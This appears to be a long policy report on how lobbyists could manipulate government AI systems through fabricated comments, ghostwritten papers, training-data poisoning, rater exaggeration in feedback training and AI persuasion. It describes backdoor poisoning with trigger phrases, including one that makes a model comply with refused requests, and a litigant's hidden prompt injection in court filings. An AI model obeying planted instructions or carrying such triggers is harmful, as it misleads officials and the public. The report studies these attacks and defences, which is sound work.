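Gudiño and colleagues tested only small models, so their results don't show how often these attacks would work on the strongest models of late 2026. They also tested only attacks that people can read, and they warn that attackers who know about a detector can write text to evade it. But the attacker in their tests controlled at least a sixth of the opinions, far more than one person would in a large consultation. Consult also limits what an attacker could achieve. Its models must choose from a list of themes that officials have approved, so an attacker might get a letter put under the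 wrong theme but couldn't dictate the report's conclusion.

Some people have already hidden instructions in documents they submitted to public bodies. A Connecticut court sanctioned a plaintiff who did this to influence any AI system that might review his filings, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court*. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the attempt didn't affect a decision. But adding a hidden sentence takes almost no effort, and a litigant can try it without knowing whether software will read it.

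### How to protect comments without silencing people

An agency can require commenters to prove who they are. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. If each person had to confirm by email before a comment counted, a company would find it much harder to comment in a stranger's name. But identity checks don't stop a campaign from paying real people to sign letters they haven't read.

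Strict checks also deter honest people. Tenants may not want their landlord to find their names in a public file, and some people will worry that the agency could leak their data. Kelly Hickler, a public engagement consultant quoted in Planning Magazine, suggests asking for something simple such as a postcode. This is less intrusive, but a company with a database of names and addresses could easily supply it.

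Checking comments after they arrive is even more likely to exclude genuine ones. Only two of the 172 people the South Coast district contacted confirmed their letters. If the district had contacted everyone and the same share had confirmed, counting only confirmed comments would have left about 230 of the 20,000, however many were genuine.

An agency can group similar letters without identifying who sent them. Software can treat 10,000 versions of one letter as a single argument and note how many people sent it. The Consultation Institute recommends identifying coordinated AI-generated responses, handling them separately and recording that they exist. However, a campaign can use a language model to make its letters look unrelated. If the agency groups letters more loosely to catch these, it will also combine letters from neighbours who independently made the same complaint.

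Coordination isn't evidence of fraud. Unions and charities have long given their members letters to sign, and many people would not write otherwise. One question in the British benefits campaign asked respondents how losing a disability payment would affect their lives. An official who discounted answers because they came through a campaign website could miss accounts that no other source would provide.

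Officials can also weigh arguments instead of counting comments. If 20,000 emails say that heat pumps are expensive, staff treat them as one claim and check whether it is true. This is the best protection against sheer volume, and it suits a tool like Consult, which can find the different arguments in many comments. But it favours people who can write a detailed case or pay someone to do so. It also discards information about strength of feeling, which matters when a rule will work only if most people accept it.

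A flood of fabricated comments can still add to the work of weighing arguments. A campaign could generate 500 different technical objections, and staff would have to check each one. If a language model weighed the objections instead, the agency would again be relying on weights that nobody had chosen, and AI-written text might be able to sway the result.

An agency can find out how many people support a rule by asking a random sample of residents. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points if everyone responds, and sending the agency 20,000 letters does not change who is in the sample. The agency needs to ask actual residents, because language models standing in for them may give different answers. It may also need to pay residents for their time and explain the proposal, since many will never have heard of it.

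A random sample excludes almost everyone who wants to speak. In a district of 17 million people, a resident has a one in 17,000 chance of being among the 1,000. A group of 5,000 heating installers who might lose work would probably have no one in the sample. The agency could keep accepting open comments for their arguments and facts, which are useful whoever sends them, and use the sample to measure support. Installers could still explain how the rule would affect their trade, but sending the explanation 20,000 times would not make it look more popular.

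## How can interested parties corrupt the data a system learns from?

Corrupted training data can affect every decision a system makes, whereas fabricated comments can distort one consultation. Officials who check an individual case will find nothing wrong with its file. A language model that advises a government learns from scientific papers, web pages and people who rate its answers. Companies sponsor papers and sometimes write them, almost anyone can publish a web page, and developers often hire outside contractors to do the rating.

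### The glyphosate review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the evidence on glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. Its listed authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee suggested "keeping the cost down" on a new paper by having the company write it and outside scientists edit it and sign their names. The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

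The journal retracted the review in late 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being listed as authors. He also objected that its conclusion on cancer relied on the company's unpublished studies, although other studies existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the acknowledgements made the involvement of Monsanto's scientists clear by thanking them.

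Van den Berg says nobody had complained to him until July 2025, when Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, asked for the retraction. They had traced what happened to the review after publication and summarise the results in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review was among the most cited 0.1 per cent of papers on glyphosate, and the vast majority of papers that cited it did not mention its origins. Public health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, kept citing it without a warning after 2017. Kaurov told the Science Media Centre, in *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, that a New Zealand guide for public health officers used it in 2024 to support a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity.

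Kaurov and Oreskes also found that three English Wikipedia articles cited the review in December 2024. Some editors had tried to remove it or add a note about the ghostwriting, but others had generally reversed their changes. *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?* (e_mln_e and Bayer, 2025), a critical review of Kaurov and Oreskes's study, defends the editors who kept the citation (Bayer is Tilman Bayer, not the company). It does so on the grounds that Wikipedia's rules on medical sources favour peer-reviewed work and no later review had faulted the ghostwritten paper's methods. The same rules keep out weakly supported claims about vaccines and painkillers, so an exception for one suspicious paper could let in many bad ones.

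Citations show that people used the review, but not that it changed any regulator's decision. The European Food Safety Authority said its experts had relied mainly on the original studies and their raw data, so ghostwriting would not affect its assessment. Two scientists told Science Media Centre much the same about other regulators. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, disagreed and pointed out that a 2016 report for New Zealand's environmental regulator cited the review and reached a similar conclusion. But other evidence could have led to that conclusion.

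In July 2026, 66 researchers called for the retraction to be reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the editor found no scientific flaw, that later panels with access to all the data reached similar conclusions, and that retracting a sound paper is censorship. Some of the signatories work or used to work for chemical companies. Helmut Greim, whose own glyphosate paper is under investigation, also signed, as did Peter Boogaard, who edits the journal that published Greim's paper. On the other side, one of the researchers who want Greim's paper retracted has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

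The editorial's argument is about whether glyphosate is safe. Most regulators think it is, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies it as "probably carcinogenic". Hidden authorship does harm even when the conclusion is correct, because readers count the paper as independent confirmation. Suppose a product has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and an honest review reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Three independent reviews that call it safe raise the probability to about 98 per cent. If one team secretly wrote all three from the same analysis, they provide only as much evidence as one review, and the probability is 80 per cent. If that team would have called the product safe whatever the evidence showed, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

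### What a model learns from a retracted paper

A language model that learns from scientific literature would probably be trained on the review itself once or a few times. It would also be trained on many of the papers that cite the review (614 in one database, 1,311 by Shaw's count), and on the Wikipedia articles and official guides that repeat its conclusion. Training makes the model better at predicting all of this text, so a claim that appears in hundreds of places becomes a likely answer to a question about glyphosate. The model doesn't normally record which paper each claim came from. When the journal publishes a retraction notice, it adds one document to a body of text in which hundreds of others treat the review as sound.

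Other retracted papers spread in the same way. Wikipedia articles with uncorrected citations to retracted research had received more than 250 million page views by October 2024, according to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025). Many of those readers would not have reached the citation, but a model that trains on Wikipedia processes the whole article.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models notice retractions. He took 161 papers that had attracted a lot of public attention and that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each title and abstract to three models that could not search the web, and asked whether the paper had been retracted. The models recognised very few:

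| Model | Retracted papers it recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models missed 125 of the retracted papers. When a model recognised a retraction, the detailed reasons it gave were usually wrong. When the models read the full text, they raised only 55 false alarms in about 49,000 answers about sound papers.

The wording of the question may have lowered the scores. It told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that this text contained no sign of a retraction. They might have identified more retractions if Thelwall had asked directly for any information they had about the paper. But an official's request for a summary of the evidence would do even less to direct a model to retractions. In an earlier test, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to evaluate each of 217 papers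 that journals had retracted or critics had flagged. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned these problems, as Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports.

A model that can search the web could check whether each paper has been retracted, but this helps only if it does the search. Labenbacher (2026) found that freely available AI tools still could not reliably detect or flag retracted medical research.

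None of these studies measured how the glyphosate review affected a model's answers. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without the review and the texts that rely on it. The difference might be small, because many regulators have reached the same conclusion from other evidence. The danger is greater on subjects where a company's paper is almost the only source.

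### How much planted text does it take?

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where an attacker can publish a page without the expertise, time or cooperative scientists needed to write a review for a scientific journal. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. This was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so corrupting them would take more planted pages.

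Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random word fragments. The attack worked if the trained model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and produced gibberish afterwards.

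The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set, more than 1,600 times that share.

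In other experiments, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their percentage. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the attack came during *fine-tuning*, the later stage in which developers train a model on example conversations to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. The trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused, and adding 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

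A lobbyist who wants a model to favour a weaker pollution limit has a harder task than the experimental attackers, whose trigger phrase made the attack easy. An attacker can choose a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the planted data. Pollution limits are discussed in a vast amount of other text, much of which disagrees with the lobbyist. The lobbyist also needs the model to change its answer to an official's ordinary question, which won't contain a secret phrase. Finally, gibberish is a simple behaviour, whereas a policy view would have to stay persuasive and consistent across many differently worded questions. Souly and colleagues say future work should test whether more complex behaviour needs more planted data.

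They also did not test whether the attack would survive the full process that turns a newly trained model into a public chatbot. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the attack. They put the planted documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker would have to hope that the developer collected the pages and didn't filter them out.

The closest evidence on opinions is a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues describe. Wan's team needed only about 100 planted examples to make a language model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. A firm might try this to make a system distrust a competitor's name. But Wan's team planted the examples in the fine-tuning data, which outsiders can't reach simply by publishing a web page, and the model was much less capable than those of 2026.

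Obscure subjects are probably the easiest to influence. Adding 250 planted documents to 100,000 about a national pollution limit would make them about a quarter of one per cent of the total, but the same number would outnumber the existing documents five to one if only 50 discussed a particular type of boiler. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) mentions "Bixonimania", an invented disease that models have treated as real. Nobody had written anything to contradict the invention before it appeared. Regulators deal with many obscure subjects, such as a new additive or a local planning dispute, where people with money at stake write most of the text.

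Planted pages can also influence a chatbot that was never trained on them. If the chatbot searches the web before it answers, a planted page can affect its reply on the day someone publishes it. Removing the page from the search results ends that effect, whereas a model trained on the page keeps what it learned after the page disappears.

### Why does a rater gain by exaggerating?

Developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, often by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which software uses the ratings to estimate how much raters value each kind of answer. Far fewer people rate answers than write web pages, so each rater has more influence. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply data for this later training and that an interested party could infiltrate them, although researchers have studied less closely how hard this would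 be in practice.

When a system averages ratings, a rater with a stake in the result can gain by overstating her view. Suppose five groups advising on a pollution limit want limits of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5. If the last group reports 23 instead of 8, the mean rises to 8, the limit that group wants. The other groups then have a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction, and soon the regulator can learn very little from the reports about what anyone wants.

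A rater who can only choose between two answers can exaggerate too. Software commonly assumes that

chance of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where g is how much more the rater values x than y. People are not perfectly consistent, so someone with a mild preference, where g is 1, will choose x about 73 per cent of the time. If she instead chooses it 95 per cent of the time, the software will infer a g of about 3. She has made her preference count three times as much by never admitting doubt.

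She can also invent an objection. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters, which is easier to follow if one cares only about how quickly a housing system decides and the other only about how thoroughly it checks. The system can work in two ways:

| | Speed | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
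| Method B | 0.75 | 0 |

If both raters are honest, the software chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them, over B, which is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. But if the first rater claims to dislike thoroughness as much as she likes speed, A's speed and thoroughness cancel out in her reported score. A's total then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the software chooses B, which still totals 0.75. Her real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater gets nothing.

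Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can cause the method they examined to produce a system of almost no value to the group, even though a very good one was available. The rater does this by making extreme claims about a feature that nobody, including her, actually cares about.

### What does a strategyproof method cost?

In the pollution example, the regulator could prevent the exaggeration by using the median, the middle report when they are sorted by size. If the last group reports 23, the reports are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 23, and the median is still 5. That group can change the result only by reporting a number below 5, which would move the limit further from the 8 it wants. The same reasoning applies to the groups that want stricter limits, and the group in the middle already gets the limit it wants.

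The median is strategyproof if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each group has one favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Some preferences don't fit this pattern. A large manufacturer might like a limit of 8 best but prefer 4 to 5, because a limit of 4 would drive its smaller competitors out of business. If it reports 2 instead of 8, the reports become 2, 2, 4, 5, 6 and the median falls from 5 to 4, so it gains by lying.

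The median also fails if one group can pretend to be several. If the last group creates two fake allies that both report 23, there are seven reports and the median rises from 5 to 6. As with fabricated comments, the regulator has to know who submitted each report.

Even when it works, the median does not reflect how far people are from the result. If three groups want a limit of 2 and two want 8, the median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the two wanted 80. The mean of the original five requests is 4.4, a compromise that gives the minority some influence. A regulator that adopts the median to discourage exaggeration therefore also disregards honest reports of how much a minority would lose.

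A language model has to weigh many features of an answer, so the problem is harder than choosing one number. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if people can have any preferences over those features, every strategyproof method with k raters will in some cases produce a result worth at most 1/k of the best available. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. That rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may both be useless. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the method, not from errors in estimating people's values.

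This is a limit on the worst case, and an ordinary group of raters might do much better. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for every feature separately, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to

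√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the possible gain. The system's shortfall from the best possible result is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first part falls as the number of raters grows, because the median of a large group tends to be close to the mean. The second part rises unless each rater also makes more comparisons. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. This is a serious practical problem because human ratings are expensive.

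The guarantee also assumes that the system can set each feature at any level without affecting the others, which is often untrue of public decisions. The assumption may be reasonable for the tone and length of a chatbot's reply, but in a transport budget, money spent on shorter journeys can't be spent on keeping neighbourhoods connected. The method's protection against dishonest raters is therefore least certain where people disagree about trade-offs and have the most reason to lie.

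### Which defences work?

A developer can keep records of where each piece of training data came from. If someone discovers that one company runs 300 apparently independent websites, the developer can find and delete everything it collected from them. An agency can also use the records to check what material about a product was in a system's training data before the system gave advice. But an accurate record of the glyphosate review would have made it look more reliable, because the record would have listed an established journal and three outside scientists.

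Disclosure of funding and authorship is meant to fill that gap, but it depends on the honesty of the people with most to hide. After the retraction, AFP quoted John Ioannidis of Stanford University as saying that such papers are "very difficult to unearth" without going deep into litigation. People also disagree about what the review disclosed. Undark says its authors declared no conflicts of interest, while e_mln_e and Bayer write that they disclosed Monsanto's funding. Software that sorted papers into "independent" and "funded by industry" would have to decide which account was right. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because a false statement gives an editor clear grounds for retraction later.

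Limits on how much any one source can contribute work best against attacks that rely on volume. If one owner's websites supply half of all the text about a parking charge, a developer can reduce their share. A limit set as a percentage of the whole training set would not stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, because even a one per cent limit would allow about 6,000 times as much text as their 250 documents contained. A developer would have to look for suspicious patterns instead, such as the same rare phrase in unrelated documents. Taking the median of ratings already limits one person's influence, as long as nobody controls several raters.

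When a journal retracts a paper, developers could also remove it from the training data and train the model again. Full retraining is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried *unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model to remove what it learned from particular material. Paul and colleagues tested this on claims from three groups of papers, including 91 that journals had retracted after 2024. They wrote several questions about each claim and divided them into two sets. They trained the model to stop giving the learned answers to one set, then tested it on the other. If the training had removed the claim itself, the model should have failed both sets.

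The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning on the retracted papers. Two techniques, GD and NPO, penalise the old answers and are designed to preserve other knowledge.

| Model and technique | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, GD | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 59 → 59 |
| OLMo, NPO | 88 → 63 | 85 → 75 | 59 → 55 |
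| Llama, GD | 85 → 68 | 76 → 75 | 65 → 65 |
| Llama, NPO | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

In the first three cases, the model gave fewer of the answers it had been trained to forget, but its score on other questions about the same claims fell much less. An agency that tested only with the original questions would overestimate how much the model had forgotten. NPO removed far more from Llama, but it also damaged the model's general knowledge. Paul and colleagues tested models with only seven or eight billion parameters and did not try methods that target where a model stores a claim.

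Even with a perfect method, a developer would have to know what to remove. Deleting the glyphosate review would leave hundreds of papers that cite it, many of which contain sound work of their own. The deletion would also have come late, since the journal took 25 years to retract the review. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that two more glyphosate papers are under investigation after critics alleged ghostwriting. Kaurov thinks these papers matter more to regulators than the review did. Their authors deny the allegations, and the publisher had not reached a decision by June 2026, so a developer who relied on retractions would still include both papers.

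A developer can't simply ask a model to find the bad papers instead. When Thelwall asked the same three models to look for clear errors of method in published articles, Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97 per cent of the articles from each journal. A developer who relied on those results would have to delete nearly every article. A ghostwritten paper might also contain no errors.

Automatically removing retracted papers from training data would create another opportunity for lobbying. *Suborning science for profit*, which is based on documents from a Monsanto lawsuit, describes how the company organised campaigns to have journals retract articles and ghostwrote others. If developers deleted every retracted paper without checking why it was retracted, a successful campaign against an inconvenient study would also remove it from the training data of models that officials consult.

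For important decisions, an agency can assemble a file of the original studies, tell the model to answer only from that file rather than from what it learned in training, and have software check every citation against a list of retractions. Companies and campaigners can then inspect the file and argue about what it leaves out. The European Food Safety Authority describes a similar process for its assessment of glyphosate. This method makes a ghostwritten summary much less important, but it is less effective against bias in the original studies, because manufacturers often carry out the safety tests that regulators require and may keep the data confidential. The model's training can also still affect how it weighs the studies.

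## Is an AI system easier to lobby than an official?

A manufacturer that wants a weaker pollution limit can try to corrupt the data behind an AI system's decision, or to win over the official if a person decides instead. Ghostwritten papers and fabricated letters mislead people as well as software, so the useful comparison is how much the same money and effort would change each one's decision.

### How officials come under influence

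Lobbying often starts with accurate information. Suppose a boiler manufacturer has paid for ten studies of a new filter, and it sends the regulator only the three that conclude the filter doesn't work. Everything it sends is accurate, but an official with no budget for her own tests may never hear of the other seven.

Money and jobs also put pressure on officials. A campaign donor rarely has to ask for a vote, because the politician knows that the next donation could go to a rival. An unelected regulator may hope to work for one of the firms she regulates, and that hope can affect her judgement even if no firm has made her an offer. Cuéllar and Huq (2022) note in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* that an agency short of money may drop a rule because it fears a lawsuit.

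Regulators also rely on data that the industry pays for. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year experiment in India, where industrial plants usually chose and paid the auditors who reported on their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a random sample of their work. The experiment showed that the usual arrangement could corrupt the reports and undermine regulation.

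The effect of lobbying on decisions is hard to measure because a company that lobbies and wins might have won anyway. Researchers get better evidence when an outside event suddenly changes who has a reason to seek influence over whom. A 2016 Chinese reform did this, although in that case local governments bought the influence and private companies sold it.

China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality. In 2016 it took the pollution monitoring stations from the cities and divided them among six companies. The cities could not choose their company and did not pay it to run the stations, but they could hire it for other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the chance that a city had hired its own monitoring company for other work rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After a city gave its company such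 a contract, the stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. Officials also took fewer air pollution actions against firms within 15 kilometres of a station.

The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to win another promotion. Fisman and colleagues found no effect where the leaders were too old. The contracts could have an innocent explanation, since a company that already has staff in a city is a convenient supplier, but convenience shouldn't depend on a leader's age. The researchers estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 per cent of any improvement from the reform in the cities that gave out these contracts. They infer the collusion from these patterns, without having observed any deals, and satellite measurements are much less precise than a station's. Still, the evidence is strong that a city could buy lenient readings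 with ordinary public contracts.

### Why a system might be easier to influence

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argue that banks would find it easier to exploit a financial regulator run by AI than one run by people. A company that uses AI against fraud can keep its system secret, change it constantly and respond at random to confuse an attacker. A regulator can't do much of this because its rules are legally expected to be transparent, fair and reasonably stable. Banks can therefore learn how the regulator will respond and design products that barely satisfy the rules while adding to risk.

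Banks already probe human supervisors this way, as Danielsson and colleagues acknowledge. They expect AI to make it easier because a bank could question the system every few seconds instead of waiting days for a reply. Suppose a rule contains a hidden limit between 1 and 1,000. If each answer reveals whether a proposal is above or below the limit, the bank can halve the range with every question and find the limit in ten. A rule with 20 separate limits takes 200 questions. That is less than four minutes at one question a second, but 600 days if a human supervisor takes three days over each reply, and she would probably become suspicious long before then.

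An agency could log the questions and restrict how many each bank can ask. These measures work less well if the agency uses a language model that anyone can buy, because a lobbyist can then practise on his own copy, which he can't do with an official. He might write 1,000 versions of a submission about a pollution limit, all stating the same facts, and send the one the model rates highest. If changes in wording typically move the rating by about five points in either direction, the best version will score about 16 points above the average.

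Officials are also somewhat harder to manipulate because they are unpredictable. Two supervisors may read the same rule differently, and a minister's reaction in a crisis depends on colleagues, voters and the events of the week. Danielsson and colleagues doubt that the public would let an agency program similar randomness into its software. Consistency therefore makes an AI system easier to manipulate, though a bank with an honest question about a rule would prefer a consistent answer.

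A method that works on one copy of a system also tends to work on the others. Suppose a lobbyist has a 10 per cent chance of persuading any one official, and 50 offices decide independently. On average he wins over five of them, and he has almost no chance of winning over more than half. If all 50 offices use the same system and he has the same 10 per cent chance of persuading it, he still wins over five on average, but he has a 10 per cent chance of winning over all 50. If somebody notices the problem, the agency can also correct all 50 at once.

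Finally, an official has something to lose. If a bribe carries a 10 per cent risk of losing £1 million in pay and pension, even an official with no conscience should refuse less than £100,000. Software has no salary or pension, so a company that manipulates it has to worry only about the consequences for itself and its staff. But a career can also be a weakness, as in the Chinese cities, where leaders had a reason to seek flattering readings because they wanted promotion.

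### Why a system might be harder to influence

A boiler company can't sway software with a bribe or the prospect of a job. Software can also apply the same rule in every office, so a firm could no longer look for a friendly inspector in another district. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, expects algorithms to make decisions more uniform, which would help agencies whose junior staff depart from official policy.

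However, specialists still have to choose the training data and keep the system up to date. Bell warns that an agency's leaders may be even less able to manage these specialists than the officials they replace. A lobbyist would then have fewer people to win over, each with more power.

Cuéllar and Huq describe the same trade-off for legislatures. Regulators may be too close to an industry, or may not work very hard. Legislators can leave them less discretion to weaken the law later by building their own judgements into the software. But industry influence can return if legislators can't trust the people who design the system or supply its training data, and those people often work for outside companies. Engstrom (2024) writes in *The Automated State* that AI is accelerating older worries about government technology, including gaming and the difficulty of overseeing bought-in systems.

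An agency can test an AI system for some kinds of favouritism by changing one detail in the files it processes. It could take 1,000 permit applications from a large political donor, replace the donor's name with that of an unknown firm and run them again. If the system approves 700 applications under the donor's name and 620 under the other, the name is affecting its decisions. No agency can run this test on an official. But the test detects only what someone thinks to look for, so it would probably miss data poisoning that took effect only when a file contained a secret phrase.

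The legal scholar Cary Coglianese makes a broader case for automation in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), suggesting that the mathematical properties of algorithms might make them "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". This is clearest with a published formula. If a legislature gives clean air twice the weight of industry's costs, the software will apply that weight in every case, whereas an official may quietly apply her own.

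The argument is weaker if nobody has chosen the weights, as when an agency asks a language model for its judgement. Software will also apply a formula exactly as written even if a lobbyist helped to write it. Bell writes that Coglianese and David Lehr themselves expect machine learning to play a limited part in making regulations, partly because that work requires value judgements. Coglianese also warns that an automated state might be less empathic, though he cautions against overrating the empathy of existing bureaucracies. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) propose a stricter condition, that agencies should adopt such tools only when the tools strengthen the foundations of the agency's legitimacy.

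The best evidence that automation can reduce human interference comes from the same Chinese monitoring network, before the private companies took it over. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when automatic equipment replaced reporting by local officials. Cities switched on different days, so the researchers could compare readings just before and just after each switch. Weather and the number of factories don't normally change sharply on the day an office installs equipment, so a sudden jump in reported pollution suggests that the earlier figures were false.

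Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier ones had been about 26 per cent too low. Online searches for face masks rose by 200 per cent in response to the new figures. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results, which held under different ways of accounting for the weather. In the full sample they found no matching jump in satellite data, which supports the view that the change was in the reports rather than the air.

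Officials then found other ways to interfere. Fisman and colleagues describe how some sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. The central government brought in private companies to stop this, and cities began giving those companies contracts.

Interference of this kind may not be limited to China. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examined a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of switching off during a 2013 traffic jam. The study found that the monitor took 33 per cent fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert.

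The Chinese equipment also had a much simpler task than an AI system that makes policy, because it measured particles and did not have to decide how much clean air was worth. The study by Greenstone and colleagues is therefore strong evidence for taking measurement away from people who will be judged on the results, but only indirect evidence about delegating a choice between competing aims.

### AI in the hands of lobbyists

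Even a government that delegates nothing will have to deal with lobbyists who use AI. An early test is now useful mainly as evidence of how quickly the technology has changed. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, asked an OpenAI model whether US congressional bills were relevant to particular companies. The model was right in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases, compared with 52.2 per cent for the previous version. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9 per cent.

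The model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for a drug company supported a bill to let the government negotiate drug prices, and contained no requests for changes that suited the company. Nay then told the model to seek higher profits and to present its requests as serving broader goals. The new letter included a request that the government consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when it negotiated. Nay thought cheap AI lobbying might help charities and ordinary citizens, but that campaign donations arguably had more influence than anything the model could write.

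Newer models are much better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

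The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

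AI also affected what people did with real money. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring about long-term public opinion than about lobbying, because a lobbyist may need an official to stay persuaded only until the vote.

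Unlike the participants, who were paid volunteers in an online survey, an official may know the subject well, have staff to check claims, and hear from the other side before deciding. Knowing more about the issue gave participants only modest protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI may have no such advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts. Experienced lobbyists spend years building such relationships. For now, AI probably helps them most by preparing arguments and answering objections quickly, but no experiment has tested this on officials.

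### Which decisions are most exposed?

Whether an official or a system is easier to influence depends on the type of decision, and direct comparisons are rare.

| Decision | Main weakness of an official | Main weakness of a system | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring pollution | Reporting a convenient number | Tampering with equipment or winning over its operator | Yes, by Greenstone and colleagues |
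| Paying a benefit under a settled rule | Favouring certain applicants | False records and gaming | No clear comparison |
| Choosing which firms to inspect | Friendship or hope of a future job | Firms learning what the system looks for | None found |
| Setting a pollution limit | Selective information, donations and jobs | Influence over objectives, training data or submissions | None found |
| Rescuing a bank | Pressure on ministers | Banks planning around predictable responses | None found, only theory |

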